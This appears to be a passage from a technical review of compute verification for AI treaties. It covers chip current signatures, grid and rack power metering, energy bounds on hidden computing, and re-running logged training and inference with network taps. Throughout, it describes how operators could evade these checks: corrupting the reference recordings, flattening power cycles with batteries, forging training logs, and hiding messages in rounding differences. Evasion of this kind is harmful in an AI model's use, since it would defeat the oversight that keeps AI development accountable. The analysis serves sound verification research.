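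The verifier needs temporary access because a recording is useful only if somebody knows what the chip was doing. Without seeing the code, an inspector might record training that the operator had labelled as inference. Recording on the operator's own machines also ensures that the reference reflects the right chips, software and models. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that is running. They suggest limiting what inspectors could leak by using a neutral party, or inspectors who live on site and have little contact with their home country. Kimpson mentions that the verifier could instead record permitted work on its own hardware, but those recordings would have to match the operator's chips.

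Kimpson tested this idea on a small scale, using the current probe described earlier. The experiment collected 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200 running a language model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a detector to recordings of this work alone. It scores each five-second window by how unusual it is compared with those recordings. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the windows in a second set of declared recordings exceed it. Because a single odd window may mean nothing, an alarm starts only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

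On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 usable episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In all 188 episodes, training and inference alternated on the chip. Kimpson's only recordings of other kinds of disguise were made while developing the method, and the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows in those recordings.

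| Detector | Disguises it had examples of | Disguises new to it |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, on-chip counters | 100% caught | 43% to 100%, depending on the disguise |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | 86% to 100% caught, on new models | 48% to 88% for the hardest, at least 99% for the others |
| Kimpson, signature check | No examples used | At least 99.9% |

The last row looks best, but Kimpson did not test the disguise that gave the other two studies the most trouble, or try to adapt any disguise to the detector. A classifier that Kimpson trained on the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, so the signature check's advantage in this experiment was that it caught as many without using any examples of training.

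### When the reference is wrong

Kimpson deliberately spoiled each of the reference's two parts, the recordings that the detector learns from and the recordings that set its threshold.

| Fault in the reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Only text generation in both parts | Flagged, but often during an alarm that had already started | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
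| Only text generation in the first part, with idle added to the second | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Training mixed into either part | Missed, once there is enough of it | No alarms |

Kimpson calls the second row a loud failure. The inspectors forgot to record the idle chip, so the monitor flags idling as suspicious and sounds an alarm almost constantly. The alarms make the monitor useless, but they also make it obvious that something is wrong.

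The third row shows a silent failure. The detector has not learned to recognise idle chips, so it gives idle windows high scores. Because the threshold must let 95 per cent of the second set pass, those scores raise it from 0.63 to 0.79. Hidden training scores below 0.79, so it passes too. The verifier receives no alarm, just as if the operator were complying.

A dishonest operator could make the monitor fail without the inspectors noticing by training while they record. When training made up about 5 per cent of the second set, the monitor no longer detected the best-hidden run. Inspectors verifying nuclear warheads face a similar difficulty. They can compare a warhead with a template, but they first have to establish that the template came from a real warhead.

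Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and then test the monitor by running training they know about. This exposes the failure in the third row, since that monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of openly run training, but it can miss a corrupted threshold. With 5 per cent of training in the second set, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of open training while missing the disguised run. The test therefore has to use training that resembles permitted work as closely as a real disguised run would.

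The inspectors would also need to visit on several days. A short reference from one day flagged 29 per cent of the text-generation windows from other days, although the declared work had not changed. The full reference, covering several sessions, flagged 0.6 per cent on the test day.

### What an alarm reveals

The signature check can be sensitive to the type of work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the detector flagged every window of prompt reading, even though the chip was running the declared model. Prompt reading is limited by the speed of the arithmetic units and text generation by that of memory, so they produce different currents. The verifier therefore has to record each declared workload, but one detector can cover them all. With prompt reading included in the reference, the detector flagged only 1 of 170 prompt-reading windows, though it had learned from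 those same windows.

The recordings cover one model doing three activities. A company that serves dozens of models to a changing number of users would have to record far more, and Kimpson did not test how the effort grows. Because the recordings all come from the same model, they also don't show whether the check would detect an operator replacing the declared model with another of similar size.

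The margin between permitted and hidden work was also small. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and windows with training or work unrelated to AI scored from 0.66 to 0.71. The overlap came from the first few seconds of each text-generation run. The threshold was 0.629, but it was set from only two short recordings and could plausibly have been as high as 0.641. The best-hidden run's lowest score was 0.658, only 0.017 above that higher value. A somewhat better disguise or a slightly different threshold could have changed the result.

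An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike the declaration. On undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor's alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time, and a higher score did not indicate that training was more likely. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that calculated updates and then discarded them, so the model learned nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which requires inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

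A verifier can use the signature check to confirm that a site does only what its operator declared. An analyst estimating what share of a country's chip-hours goes to training needs a classifier, because the signature check shows only that a workload differs from the declaration, not what the workload is.

### From one chip to 100,000

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds manageable until a verifier has to watch a large cluster. If the rate carried over to 100,000 chips with separate probes, the expected number of false alarms would be

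100,000 chips ÷ 8.8 hours per alarm ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour

or about three every second. No inspectorate could follow them up.

The real figure could be much lower or much higher, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came during that idle time. Kimpson's monitor ran on declared inference for less than half an hour and raised no alarms, but so short a test is consistent with as many as 6.3 alarms an hour (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 busy chips.

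Suppose the verifier could handle one false alarm a day across the cluster's 100,000 chips. Each chip could then raise, on average, only one every 100,000 days, or 274 years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is this low, the verifier would need about 300,000 chip-days without an alarm. The cluster could provide these in three days, but the verifier would have to know that nobody was training during that time.

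The classifier for on-chip counters has a similar problem. If it wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of windows on 100,000 chips, about 3,000 chips would be under suspicion at any moment. A regulator can reduce these false alarms by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more training.

A verifier could reduce the burden by looking for alarms that coincide. If false alarms were independent and lasted about ten seconds, some 30 of the 100,000 chips would be giving one at any moment, scattered across the building. A hidden training run on 1,000 chips would then stand out. But false alarms may well not be independent, because a software update or a sudden rise in demand could change the current of every chip at once, and Kimpson tested only one chip.

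Another option is to use fewer meters. With one meter for every 72 chips, the same rate would produce about 160 alarms an hour. But each meter would read the combined current of 72 chips, and Kimpson has not tested the signature check on combined currents.

### One meter for many chips

A verifier adding a meter to an existing data centre would probably put it on a rack (a cabinet of servers) or on the building's supply. There, the dip in power that marks an optimizer update on one chip is harder to see, but the pause when chips exchange gradients together is clearer. When Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100, the training cycle changed its power by only a few watts out of about 370. In large clusters, power drops by around 30 per cent at each exchange. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, during which the data centre's power use jumped by tens of megawatts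 at once.

Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell if the main job in their simulated power traces was training or inference. The main job accounts for 90 per cent of the AI load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest.

A simple test for a regular beat fails because the beat drifts as chips heat up or slow down. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out in each frame. It then looks for the sequence of frequencies, one per frame, with the highest score:

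score = average over frames of (prominence of the chosen frequency − penalty for moving away from the previous frame's frequency)

Training leaves a line that such a path can follow even as the line drifts. Inference leaves scattered noise, so a path has to jump between peaks and loses points for each jump. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute windows. When the drift was moderate, the better of two simpler tests detected 23 per cent.

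A fairly basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, each reading covers about one whole training cycle, so the high and low phases cancel out and detection falls to about a third. The 15-minute or hourly readings that utilities collect for billing cannot show the cycle at all.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight general ways of disguising the cycle. Under seven of them, the method still caught at least three-quarters of five-minute windows, and usually nearly all. The eighth, in its most effective form, hid 73 per cent of windows, but combining the evidence from a whole day still caught 87 per cent of those runs. In a test with a very small model, this disguise also took 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

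With day-long monitoring, there were only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the main training run. At that rate, one meter on a building with 100,000 chips would raise a false alarm about once every two years if the verifier restarted the test daily. This estimate assumes that real inference behaves like the simulated inference, which Kimpson and colleagues have not checked against measurements.

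Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers metering still further away, on the lines that carry electricity from local substations to customers, and reports that the training cycle is detectable there too. Most of the paper relies on the simpler fact that AI chips run day and night. A hidden group of 16 H100s with its cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A typical business closes at night, so its average demand is only about half its peak. In one sample of buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, just 0.8 per cent had a load as flat as a group of chips would produce. A small site with its own meter would therefore be conspicuous, but finding one that shares a meter with a factory using at least five times as much power would require physical inspections. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of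 inspections needed is similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections that the US agency OSHA carries out each year.

A regular cycle in a building's power use does not prove that training is taking place, because large batches of inference, scientific programs and the chips' own power management can also produce one. Batteries can hide the cycle by charging and discharging in step with it, which flattens the load. A data centre may install such batteries for the sake of the grid, and the verifier would then have to put the meter between the batteries and the chips.

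Permitted training is a more common complication. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared main job is inference, but many data centres also fine-tune models or train small ones, and the method would detect those runs too. To enforce a cap, the verifier would then have to estimate the size of each run, and a site's total energy use sets only a loose upper limit on that size.

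## How much undeclared computing a power meter can miss

To enforce a cap on training runs or do compute accounting, a verifier needs to know how much computing a chip has done, which a classifier that recognises training does not show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggested estimating the total by multiplying the chips' power draw by their energy efficiency, but warned that this might produce only a "menu of options", such as one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was running a finished model.

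In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work a known chip could do before its total energy use exceeded what the declared work alone might have needed. For an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, the worst case is between 41 and 116 per cent of the chip's capacity. Undeclared chips elsewhere on the grid, which Parshall looks for, are a separate problem.

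### From watts to operations

The calculation starts from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation takes. P₀ is the overhead, the power used by leakage, cooling and everything else apart from computing. The verifier's meter measures only P. Suppose a chip draws 200 watts above its overhead. It is doing 100 trillion operations a second if each takes 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but 400 trillion if each takes half a picojoule.

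A chip spends energy mainly on switching transistors, so r depends on how many transistors an operation switches and at what voltage. The verifier therefore can't measure r once and divide every energy reading by it. Kimpson and colleagues split r into four factors. They measured three by having an A100 multiply matrices of the same size in 60 combinations of format, data and memory use.

| Factor | Why it changes the energy per operation | Highest ÷ lowest |
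|---|---|---|
| Number format | Multiplying 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit ones | 13.5 |
| Data | Circuits use energy when bits change, and a stream of zeros changes very few | 1.88 |
| Where the data are stored | Fetching numbers from more distant memory switches more circuits | 1.04 |
| Voltage | The energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 (assumed) |

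The most efficient combination used 0.79 picojoules per operation and the least efficient used 19.5, about 25 times as much. Storage had little effect because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times, but it would probably matter more for work that depends more on memory. The voltage figure is an estimate because the researchers could not control the chip's clock speed, which determines the voltage.

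Other researchers have found that the data a chip processes can by itself change how much power the chip draws. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews several such measurements. In one, an A100 drew 67 per cent more power when it multiplied matrices of random numbers than when it multiplied matrices of the same size filled with fixed numbers. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that random inputs flip more bits from one cycle to the next.

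Engineers can predict power accurately when they know what a chip is doing. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) counted the operations and data transfers in matrix calculations on a B200, a much newer chip, and predicted the energy from those counts with an average error of 0.69 per cent. A verifier doesn't have the operator's counts and must infer the computing from the power reading alone.

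### Two limits on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues use β for the largest amount of hidden computing that the verifier cannot rule out. They express it as a fraction of the operations the chip could perform in the same period at its peak rate in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the chip could have done hidden work equal to half its peak capacity without the energy total looking suspicious. The declared work uses a fraction h of that capacity.

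Energy sets the first limit. The verifier does not know exactly what the declared work cost, so it has to accept any total up to the highest plausible cost plus the highest plausible overhead. If the true cost was lower, the difference could have gone into hidden work:

energy limit = [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ ÷ F_max] ÷ r_hidden

r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead, and F_max is the chip's peak rate in the declared format.

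The second limit is machine time, since hidden work can run only when the declared work leaves the chip free:

time limit = γ × (1 − h)

The factor γ is the chip's peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by its peak speed in the declared work's format. An A100 can do 624 trillion operations a second with 8-bit whole numbers and 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so γ is 2 if the declared work uses 16 bits and the hidden work uses 8. The hidden work has to stay within both limits, so β is the smaller of the two.

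Suppose the declared work takes up half the chip's capacity (h = 1/2), an average of 156 trillion operations a second. Each declared operation could have used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, which at that rate leaves 170 watts of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the overhead adds 41 watts. A hidden operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so these 211 watts could power about 414 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.33 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. But the chip has only half its time left for hidden work, and at double speed it can fit in 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1 machine's worth. β is therefore 1, so the verifier cannot rule out that the chip did as many hidden operations as it could have done declared ones in the whole period.

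| Share of capacity declared (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

When an operator declares more work, the uncertainty about energy grows, so more undeclared computing could go unnoticed, but there is less free time to do it in. The two limits are equal when declared work takes up 42 per cent of capacity, where β reaches its maximum of 1.16. Since the operator decides how much work to declare, a verifier who wants a guarantee has to plan for this maximum.

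### The gap between the bound and a real chip

The figure of 1.16 assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which perhaps no real job can achieve. To measure how much a chip could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs on another A100. Both jobs in a pair did the same number of declared operations and used nearly the same total energy, but one also did undeclared work. The largest amount of undeclared work that still passed the energy test was 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

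In that test the declared work used 21.6 per cent of capacity, and the formula gives a maximum of 0.72 at that level. One reason for the gap is that the formula uses Nvidia's published peak speeds, and real programs are slower. In the researchers' programs, 8-bit work ran only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work. Using those measured speeds in the formula lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.91.

A β of 0.41 is too large for a verifier who has to enforce a cap with only a power meter. But an operator might not be able to train a model with that much hidden computing. The hidden operations in the bound use 8-bit numbers, and they use very little energy because they multiply zeros, which computes nothing useful.

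### What more information is worth

The figure of 1.16 also assumes that the verifier has confirmed the declared number format. Without that check, an operation could have used anywhere from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, and the energy limit would rule out almost nothing. Each row of the next table adds one condition to those in the rows above.

| Added condition | What it changes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
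| The verifier has confirmed the declared number format | Declared operations take 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the operator's clock speed | That range shrinks to about 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles the AI work that the researchers measured | The lowest cost of a hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
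| The chip was in use throughout | Uncertainty about the overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-running helps because the verifier can measure on its own hardware how much energy the declared work needs. But two chips never use exactly the same amount. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s and found differences of 2 to 3 per cent, which is the basis for the 0.05-picojoule gap. They did not compare different types of chip. If the gap were 0.2 picojoules, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

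The verifier also needs to know the clock speed of the operator's chip, because a measurement made at one speed does not apply at another. *GreenLLM* (2025) found that the energy an A100 needs to process prompts at a given rate falls and then rises as clock speed increases. If the operator's clock speed is unknown, β stays near 1, so re-running the work improves little on confirming the number format. Trusted readings from the chip, locked clocks or an antenna beside the rack might solve this, but Kimpson and colleagues say that none of these is ready to deploy. For now, a verifier with a power meter is limited to the first row.

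The third row depends on an assumption about what the operator is hiding, and the verifier cannot check that assumption with the meter. Kimpson and colleagues measured part of a real language model, converted to 8-bit numbers and processing real text, in two configurations. The one that used less energy took about five times as much per operation as multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy could supply about a fifth as many hidden operations. Other useful work might use less energy per operation than either configuration.

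Most of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. If a trusted on-site instrument measured it directly, β would fall to 0.030.

The hidden work may instead use 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues consider this likely for anyone secretly training a leading model, because they do not regard 8-bit whole numbers as viable for its main training. Assuming 16-bit work lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the work at a known clock speed. The table's 0.071 and 0.059 do not apply here because they are based on 8-bit work.

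Even a small β can allow a lot of hidden computing at a large site. At their peak rate, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could do about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days. If the A100 results carried over to that cluster, a β of 0.34 would allow up to 2.6 × 10²⁶ hidden operations, and a β of 0.059 would allow up to 4.6 × 10²⁵. The smaller figure is less than half the former American reporting threshold but more than four times the EU's. A verifier could therefore have good evidence that most of a site's work was declared but be unable to rule out a hidden run above the EU's threshold.

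### What the calculation assumes

The results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the meter and the declared work ran. An operator who declared a job but never ran it could use all of that job's energy for something else, and the meter's total would still look normal. The verifier therefore has to confirm the declared work in another way, for example by re-running samples of it.

Kimpson and colleagues took all their measurements on single A100s and read the energy from the chip's own counter, which they could trust in a laboratory. An external meter would also pick up cooling and losses in power conversion, adding to the uncertainty about the overhead. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the formula to a whole data centre, where the operator could divide the declared work among the chips in many ways.

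Newer chips may let an operator hide more computing. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 7,700 trillion operations a second on a B200 with 4-bit numbers and 1,926 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so γ could be 4. If the A100's energy figures stayed the same, the worst case would rise from 1.16 to about 1.56. But those figures would change too, because low-precision work can draw much less power. In one test in *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025), another chip of the same generation drew about 17 watts with 4-bit numbers and 46 with 8-bit ones. 4-bit numbers are so imprecise that they are mainly used to run finished models, so it is unclear how much of the extra hidden computing would be useful for training.

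### Why training is easier to recognise than to measure

Gargiulo and Kulp could identify training with 97 per cent accuracy because their classifier relies on how the current changes over time. Their probe does not register steady current, and the classifier does not use the signal's overall size, so the dip during an optimizer update can be visible whether each operation takes one picojoule or two. Kimpson's signature check also uses features that do not depend on signal size, and Kimpson and colleagues' method for whole buildings tracks the rhythm of the training cycle.

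The calculation of β uses only the total energy. It allows the energy per operation and the overhead to vary freely within their ranges, and under that assumption the timing of the power draw gives no further information about the amount of work. Real chips cannot change their power arbitrarily fast, so a verifier who modelled this limit could probably learn more from the full power trace.

Baker and colleagues also describe a way to account for computing without converting watts into operations. The verifier uses power meters only to measure how many hours the chips were active, then calculates how many hours the declared work should have taken on well-run chips. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation. If the chips were active for 8 million hours, the operator would have to explain the other 1.1 million.

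This method can make an inefficient operator look dishonest. At 30 per cent utilisation, the same run would take 9.3 million chip-hours, and 2.3 million would appear unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the utilisation developers achieve in practice and giving operators technical help to reach it. They acknowledge that this help would transfer technology to the other side, but expect the efficiency gains to be limited because developers already commonly achieve around 50 per cent in training.

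## Re-running samples of declared work

The most direct way to confirm that a declared job ran, which a power meter cannot do, is to repeat part of it. A computer that starts from the same numbers and follows the same program should arrive at the same result. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for customers who pay someone else to train a model, contrasts this with tests of the finished model, which can help settle who owns the model or whether certain data went into it, but do not establish that the developer followed the declared training process.

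### From the log to the comparison

For a training run, the check has six steps.

1. The operator keeps a log of each segment of the run, with the code, the data in order, the settings, and the state of the model at the start and end. Developers save such states, called checkpoints, anyway, so that they can resume after a crash.
2. The operator calculates a cryptographic hash of each item and sends the hashes to the verifier. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Anyone who has the file can recompute it, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file or, in practice, find a different file with the same hash.
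3. The verifier picks some segments at random.
4. The operator hands over the files for those segments, normally to a mutually trusted facility, which checks them against the hashes.
5. The facility loads the starting checkpoint and runs the declared code on the declared data.
6. The facility compares the result with the checkpoint that the operator recorded for the end of the segment.

Step 2 must come before step 3, because an operator who knew the sample in advance could prepare honest records for those segments alone. Each segment must also start from the state in which the previous one ended, or the operator could assemble a false history from pieces of different runs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides both training and inference into blocks of this kind. Each block depends only on the states at its boundaries, so several machines can check different blocks at the same time.

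Inference is simpler to check because each request is short. The log contains the prompt, the model and the answer, and the facility runs the model on the prompt again.

### From ownership disputes to arms control

Jia and colleagues introduced the method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to help developers prove they had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer saves checkpoints and the order of the data. A checker repeats the steps that changed the parameters most and accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded one. Other researchers soon produced false records that passed, with much less computing than real training requires. They crafted data that moved the model from one recorded checkpoint to within the permitted distance of the next.

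In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit adapted the idea to treaties. A government breaking a treaty would not volunteer a record of the offending training run, as a developer in an ownership dispute would. Shavit therefore proposed that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the parameters in their memory. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for each one. This works only if the operator cannot alter the chips' logging.

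*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi et al., 2023) explores ways to detect false data in a training record with less computation. A model does slightly better on text it has just been trained on, so if a checkpoint shows no such improvement on a passage the operator claims to have just used, the claim is probably false. The paper's method also has the verifier check that the initial parameters were random, so that an operator cannot pass off a secretly trained model as untrained.

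Baker and colleagues combined re-running on physically secured chips with the power-meter accounting described earlier. The problems they list as unsolved include detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. Vulnerability to this kind of deception had undermined proof-of-learning.

The most detailed recent design is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that Naci Cankaya of MIRI published in June 2026. Cankaya expects totals, such as a model's training FLOP or a country's split between training and inference, to be too coarse to prevent covert development. The draft proposes keeping evidence that identifies each pass through a model, collected with network taps.

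### What a network tap adds

A network tap records the data passing between machines. In Cankaya's design, the operator divides the chips into units, and all data entering or leaving a unit pass through a tap. For inference, a unit can be as small as a few hundred chips. The tap cuts the traffic into short stretches and sends out a hash of each one. A split optical fibre carries the same hashes to the operator and the verifier. The operator recalculates them to check that the tap is sending nothing else, and the verifier stores them for later challenges. The operator keeps the traffic itself, or the means to reproduce it, and lists which hashes belong to each job.

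A tap gives the verifier hashes of the data that left the machines, and any log the operator later produces has to match them. Without a tap, the verifier has to trust the operator that the log describes what the machines did.

The tap does not interpret the data, which keeps it simple and hard to hack, but the stretches of traffic it hashes do not line up with jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers a tap that makes one hash for every 150 packets, with one token per packet. If two answers have 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the verifier has to re-run both requests to check it. Longer stretches leave fewer hashes to store but more work to re-run for each check, and checking a single hash for a month of traffic would mean re-running the entire month.

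The method also requires almost all outgoing traffic to be reproducible. The same cables carry logins, file transfers and management messages, and Cankaya says it is an open question how much of this traffic an operator could explain. Training is harder to tap than inference because chips exchange gradients over much faster internal links. Either one unit has to enclose the entire training cluster, or the verifier has to tap those links, probably recording only random samples. The engineering firm Amodo Design is still investigating whether simple optical splitters work at such speeds under realistic conditions.

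### How many samples are enough

Suppose a fraction f of the segments are false and the verifier checks k of them at random. Each sample has a probability of 1 − f of being honest, so the probability of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the declared segments are false and the verifier checks 300 chosen at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

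| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of segments, so a verifier needs no more samples for a huge cluster than for a small one. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the verifier needs roughly 3/f samples.

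The 100,000-chip cluster from earlier can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days. Its operator would have to falsify about 3.2 per cent of the segments to pass off a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP as declared work, and 92 samples would expose this with 95 per cent probability. Checking also takes little compute. If a segment is one ten-second training step on 10,000 chips, repeating it takes 28 chip-hours. Repeating 300 such segments takes about 8,300 chip-hours, compared with the 216 million the cluster would have supplied in that quarter. A facility with 100 equally fast chips could finish in three and a half days if the model fitted in their memory.

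The formula assumes that every segment uses the same number of chip-hours. But an operator's log might list ten million short chats and one enormous training run. If the verifier picked each entry with equal probability, it would almost never pick the training run, so a job's chance of selection needs to be proportional to its chip-hours.

This calculation also assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it. If a skilled forger could pass half of these checks, the chance of detection with 300 samples would fall from 95 to 78 per cent, and the verifier would need about 600 samples to bring it back to 95 per cent.

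Repeated audits favour the verifier. Cankaya assumes that a government breaking an agreement wants to stay hidden, so a single failed check could ruin its plan. If the verifier checked only 100 samples a month, an operator who falsified 1 per cent of segments would have a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection in the first month, but less than a one in 100,000 chance of escaping it for the whole year.

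### Why the same program can give different results

A mismatch is strong evidence only if honest work reproduces reliably, and AI work often does not. Computers round decimal numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In an example from a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model adds very long lists of numbers, and the chip divides each list among many circuits.

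The forum post summarises *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines. The company traced most of the variation in inference to batch size, the number of requests that a chip processes together. The software may split up the same sum differently for a batch of five than for a batch of fifty, which can change how the result is rounded. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and the model then continues from the changed text. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. In one test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even with the random choice of words switched off.

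Training results can also vary because of the order in which a chip adds numbers, which the technical report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese language model, describes as the typical cause. The order often changes because many circuits add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

#### Making the work repeatable

One remedy is to replace the chip's kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This rules out some of the faster ways of dividing the work. In Thinking Machines' test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the new kernels, which is about 62 per cent more time, or 38 per cent fewer answers an hour.

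Later versions have less overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 34.35 per cent with kernels that build on those of Thinking Machines. DeepSeek uses repeatable kernels throughout training and inference and describes the overhead as "minimal", but gives no overall percentage. *Detent* (2026) claims "near-stock speed" in its title for a system that also makes the choice among such kernels independent of batch size. DeepSeek accepts the overhead because repeatable runs are easier to debug, so some developers may adopt the technique without a treaty.

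*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, an approach with less overhead that enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it. This would be of little help to a verifier, because the operator must not know in advance which requests the verifier will pick.

Another remedy is to let the order of additions vary and record it. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya reproduces a model's output to the last bit without changing the kernels. The operator has to disclose the type of chip, the exact parameters, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the operator can log one number per pass. A different type of processor can then imitate the original order. Cankaya demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model, with an emulator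 not built for speed. Slow emulation is tolerable when the verifier repeats only a few hundred samples, but it would take much longer for a model hundreds of times larger.

#### Accepting small differences

The verifier can also tolerate small differences, as Jia and colleagues did. *Trusting What You Cannot See* takes this approach so that operators can keep their ordinary hardware and software. *OVIG* compares gradients and bases the permitted difference on measurements of honest runs.

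A dishonest operator can exploit any tolerance for small numerical differences between the original run and the re-run. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* warns that an operator could encode secret messages in differences that look like rounding errors, or modify the software to hide additional computing. Statistical tests can limit the size of such messages but cannot rule them out. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classes replaying checkpoints as a cheap method whose guarantees are statistical, unlike those of a cryptographic proof.

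Too strict a comparison can flag honest work. If a faulty chip or an incomplete log spoiled one honest segment in every 1,000, a sample of 300 would contain at least one mismatch 26 per cent of the time. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, but that a violator could blame every mismatch on a fault if the verifier were too lenient. The draft therefore calls for tests that identify the usual causes of false alarms and an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches. A file that is missing or does not match its hash counts as an outright failure by the operator.

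### What a match leaves open

A match confirms that the declared program turns the declared inputs into the declared output. If a tap recorded the output at the time, the match is also good evidence that the declared job ran. But an operator could run its declared customer work on half of a site's chips and secretly train a model on the rest, and every sample of the declared work would still match.

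Only compute accounting, which compares confirmed work with all the chip-hours available, can show that nothing else ran. A hypothetical ninety-day ledger for the earlier site, which has 10,000 chips, shows how much work could still be hidden.

| Entry | Million chip-hours | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 21.6 | Counting chips |
| Customer inference | 12.0 | Re-running samples |
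| Fine-tuning | 4.0 | Re-running samples |
| Research experiments | 2.5 | Re-running samples |
| Training steps repeated after crashes | 0.6 | Re-running samples |
| Idle or under repair | 1.2 | Power meters and inspections |
| Unexplained | 1.3 | |

At the speed assumed earlier, 1.3 million chip-hours are enough for about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if 300 samples all matched, the verifier could say with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than about 1 per cent of the 19.1 million chip-hours of declared work was false. That 1 per cent adds 0.19 million chip-hours and brings the possible hidden computing to about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over a fifth of the EU's threshold, so five such sites working together could just exceed it.

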